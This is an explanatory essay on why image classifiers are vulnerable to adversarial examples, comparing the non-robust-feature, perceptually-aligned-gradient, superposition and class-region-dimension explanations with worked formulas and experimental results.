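Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. New networks could not learn to classify from the perturbed images, so some adversarial images contain no predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of fragility. They also use Nakkiran's result to support their explanation of transfer. When they trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the architectures that learned most were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

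Gabriel Goh also noted that a perturbation towards "truck" may add a faint but robust trace of a truck, from which a new network could learn. Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels. The control experiment also suggests leakage, since perturbations from a robust network still gave 25.2 per cent accuracy with random labels. Leakage can hardly explain the results with shifted labels, because the robust features in that version mostly point to the wrong answer.

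Goh also points out that the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, meaningless pattern can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. An attacker would then exploit the meaningless part. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but reply that a network trained on such perturbations would not do well on ordinary images. Their experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than their definition does.

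Some evidence suggests that people are not completely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the features are useful and suggests that people may lack the acuity to see them. But it also describes experiments in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images tested. Guessing a machine's answer from a choice of labels is still a much weaker ability than classifying by such patterns.

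### Gradients that resemble the object

If adversarial training stops a network from using non-robust features, its input gradient should show the features that remain. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks as images, only scaling and clipping the values. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

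Multi-step ascent with a budget much larger than the one used in training produced noisy versions of the original picture on ordinary networks, but on robust networks the result often looked like a member of another class. This is also evidence that the robustness does not come from gradient masking, because following a masked gradient would be unlikely to produce recognisable objects.

Ilyas and colleagues give a simple model of the effect. Two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The most accurate linear classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better guide to the class, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The weights are 1 and 40, and the gradient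 points 83 degrees away from the line joining the class averages.

In this model, robust training has the effect of replacing each variance σ² with

½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴)

where λ falls as the attack budget grows. With λ = 4, the weights become about 0.69 and 0.36, and the gradient points only 22 degrees away from the line between the averages. The change costs accuracy, which falls from 98.7 to 85.4 per cent. The geometry is that of a tilted boundary, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data because the direction of low variance predicts the class.

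Methods other than adversarial training can also produce such gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse by training networks to have image-like gradients. They found that the networks became more robust, and that better alignment gave more robustness.

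Much of this evidence depends on how pictures look to the researchers, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warned in 2020. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a numerical test. It compares input gradients with separate estimates of the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the data distribution. The similarity rose with robustness at first, but on small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks became both less accurate and less aligned. The paper's explanation is that the best-aligned networks are accurate and ignore changes that lead away from the set of natural images, so their gradients must point along that set. Excessively robust networks ignore nearly all changes, so their gradients can show little.

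### Features that share directions

Even when a network uses sensible features, it may store them in a way that makes it fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use "feature" for a property that a network represents internally, such as the presence of fur. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and that the feature's strength is the distance moved in that direction.

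A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. It can represent more than n features if their directions overlap a little, an arrangement known as superposition. Let feature i have strength aᵢ and a direction fᵢ of length 1. The apparent strength of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over the other features i

The sum is interference, and it is small on a typical image because few features are present. A negative constant added before a ReLU can then remove it. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the direction of each push so that all the interference adds up. The pattern in the pixels then looks like noise because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Later layers can amplify the result in the same way.

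Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy models that extend 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. Each model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. If it stores every feature as a vector of length 1, a feature's squared overlaps with all 100 features, including itself, add up to at least 5 on average. For a typical output whose ReLU is on, the most harmful input change of a given L2 length therefore moves the output at least about √5, or 2.2, times as far as it would if the features didn't overlap.

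They varied superposition by changing how often each feature is present, since a model can overlap features more safely when they rarely occur together. They trained 30 models, with each feature present in 10 to 100 per cent of inputs depending on the model. They then attacked each model by adding a little random noise and taking one gradient step a tenth as long as an average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the model stores features in opposite pairs. When they calculated the attack from the model's known weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

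Rarer features also change the inputs on which the attack is tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make models with more superposition look more robust, which would hide the effect rather than create it. They then ran the experiment in reverse by training new models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. These models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In two models they compared closely, the average interference between features was twice as high in the more vulnerable one.

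The measure of superposition is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. It counts features correctly only if each feature's vector has a length near 1, so adversarial training could also lower the measure by shortening the vectors. The robust models were often even less vulnerable than their superposition predicts, so the way the features overlap or the length of their vectors must also matter.

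### From toy models to a ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, and Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition directly. They instead compared ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths, and estimated superposition indirectly using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder tries to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, which should be harder when features overlap.

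At every number of active entries Gorton and Lewis tried, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. They say they know of no change other than reduced superposition that would produce this result. But the robust networks' activations might vary in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. The experiment shows how adversarial training affects reconstruction accuracy, an indirect measure of superposition, but it cannot show that reducing superposition makes a real network robust.

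They also counted the dictionary entries that were active on clean and altered images. If attacks use interference, they should activate more entries.

| Part of the network | Clean images | One gradient sign step | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

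The multi-step attack nearly triples the count in the last stage, as one would expect if interference builds up from layer to layer. The single step raises it by less than 2 per cent. If the single step fooled this network as often as it fools other ordinary networks, the network can give a wrong answer without many extra features in the last stage.

### How widely the images of one class spread

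Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled this set by following the gradient from noise, and collected up to a million images. Their figure of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is the participation ratio of these images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, the ratio is

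(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

It equals m if the variance is the same in m directions and zero in the rest. If ten directions have variance 100 and the other 3,062 have variance 1, it is about 160, because it gives more weight to directions along which the images vary more.

A second measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. When images vary in many dimensions, these two distances are almost equal. By this measure, the network's images have at least 500 dimensions, and photographs of a class have about 20. The figure of 500 is a lower bound because the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

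The ellipsoid model that Salvatore and colleagues use to connect dimension with fragility has a simple formula. The class is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 per dimension in squared distance. A point can reach the ellipsoid without moving along the ellipsoid's own directions, except where it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. The expected squared distance is therefore about

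(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, and the second term applies only if √(d/6) is larger than R. Each added dimension removes 1/6 from the first term. At full dimension the first term is zero. With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, between 6 and 30, the second term is about 11. Their stated distance is about 50, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

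Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower dimensions. In the most robust networks, the average participation ratio was about 250, still far above the roughly 10 for photographs. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the class images rose from near zero to about 600. Both patterns also appeared on ImageNet.

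Most, but not all, of the images collected in this way look like noise. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This agrees with Tsipras and colleagues, who found image-like gradients in robust networks.

The correlation has gaps that the model does not explain. One network, trained with the random-start sign steps of Wong, Rice and Kolter, was 43 per cent accurate under attack, although its classes had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. An ellipsoid with 250 dimensions would lie a distance of about 22 from a random point, more than twelve times the length of a full sign step at 8/255, yet the most robust networks misclassified more than a quarter of attacked images.

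### What starting from noise does to the measured dimension

Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a short climb makes a network confident, the final image is still almost entirely the starting noise. The measured dimension must then be close to 3,072, whatever the rest of the class region looks like.

Salvatore and colleagues do not test whether this raises their figure, for example by measuring the dimension again from other starting points. Their appendix suggests that the starting point matters for ordinary networks. Those networks' images have variances around 0.1 in nearly all directions, close to the starting noise's 1/12, and a frequency spectrum as flat as that of white noise. Salvatore and colleagues interpret both as properties of the class region. However, they attribute the images' higher contrast compared with photographs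 partly to the gradient search, which tends to push features to extremes.

Repeating the distance measurement from photographs, using the class "truck", gave slightly shorter distances than starting from noise. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare distances but does not check the dimensions.

In the strict sense, the region has the same dimension for every network. Small changes to an image change a network's confidence only slightly, so every image above the 90 per cent threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. That ball has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. The participation ratio measures how the search spreads its images within the region. It falls when the search has to remove much of the starting noise or add larger changes in a few directions. Both also move the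 search further from its starting point, so the correlation between measured dimension and distance is partly built into the method.

The result still shows that a small change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network confidently assign it to any chosen class. Small changes mostly don't have this effect on robust networks.

### Compatible explanations and conflicting predictions

The explanations can all hold in one network. Photographs may contain thousands of weak clues, and a network with limited room may store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Small changes to many of these clues would then make the network confident in any class, even when the starting image is noise. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment this way, describing the perturbations as interfering combinations of useful features. They also expect adversarial training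 to reduce accuracy, because less superposition leaves room for fewer features. Ilyas and colleagues expect the same reduction, but because the network stops using some useful features.

Fragility does not require superposition, however. The logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet a gradient sign step raised its error rate to 99 per cent. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier is also enough to produce fragility.

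The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by interference alone. If a perturbation towards "frog" consisted of unrelated patterns that happen to overlap with "frog" in one network, a new network with different overlaps would learn nothing about real frogs from it. The 43.7 per cent accuracy implies that the patterns occur in real frogs, or that networks trained on the same photographs develop similar overlaps. Interference peculiar to one network would produce perturbations like Nakkiran's, which do not transfer to other networks or help a new network learn to classify real images. Comparing the overlaps in several separately trained networks would help to decide between these possibilities.

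Salvatore and colleagues make the strongest prediction, that a network cannot be robust unless the dimension of its class regions falls. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classes are a counterexample. A classifier that averages the right half of the picture tolerates any change of less than half the pixel range. Slightly brightening the right half of a noise image makes the classifier confident in "white", so the images the search finds vary in nearly all 10,000 dimensions. The classifier is robust because real members of the two classes lie far from the boundary, while noise lies close to it. The correlation across 18 networks may therefore describe how current training methods make networks robust, rather than a condition every robust network must meet.

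The same reasoning supports Salvatore and colleagues' objection to Ilyas and colleagues that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because their class regions also become more compact. If a network merely ignored a pattern, the search would leave the noise along that pattern untouched, and the measured dimension would stay high. The fall from about 3,060 to 250 means that robust networks have also become less confident about noisy images. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network normally on images matched to a robust network, and measuring its class regions would separate the two effects. If those regions still spread in about 3,000 dimensions despite the network's added robustness, removing non-robust features would be enough to make a network more robust without making its class regions compact.
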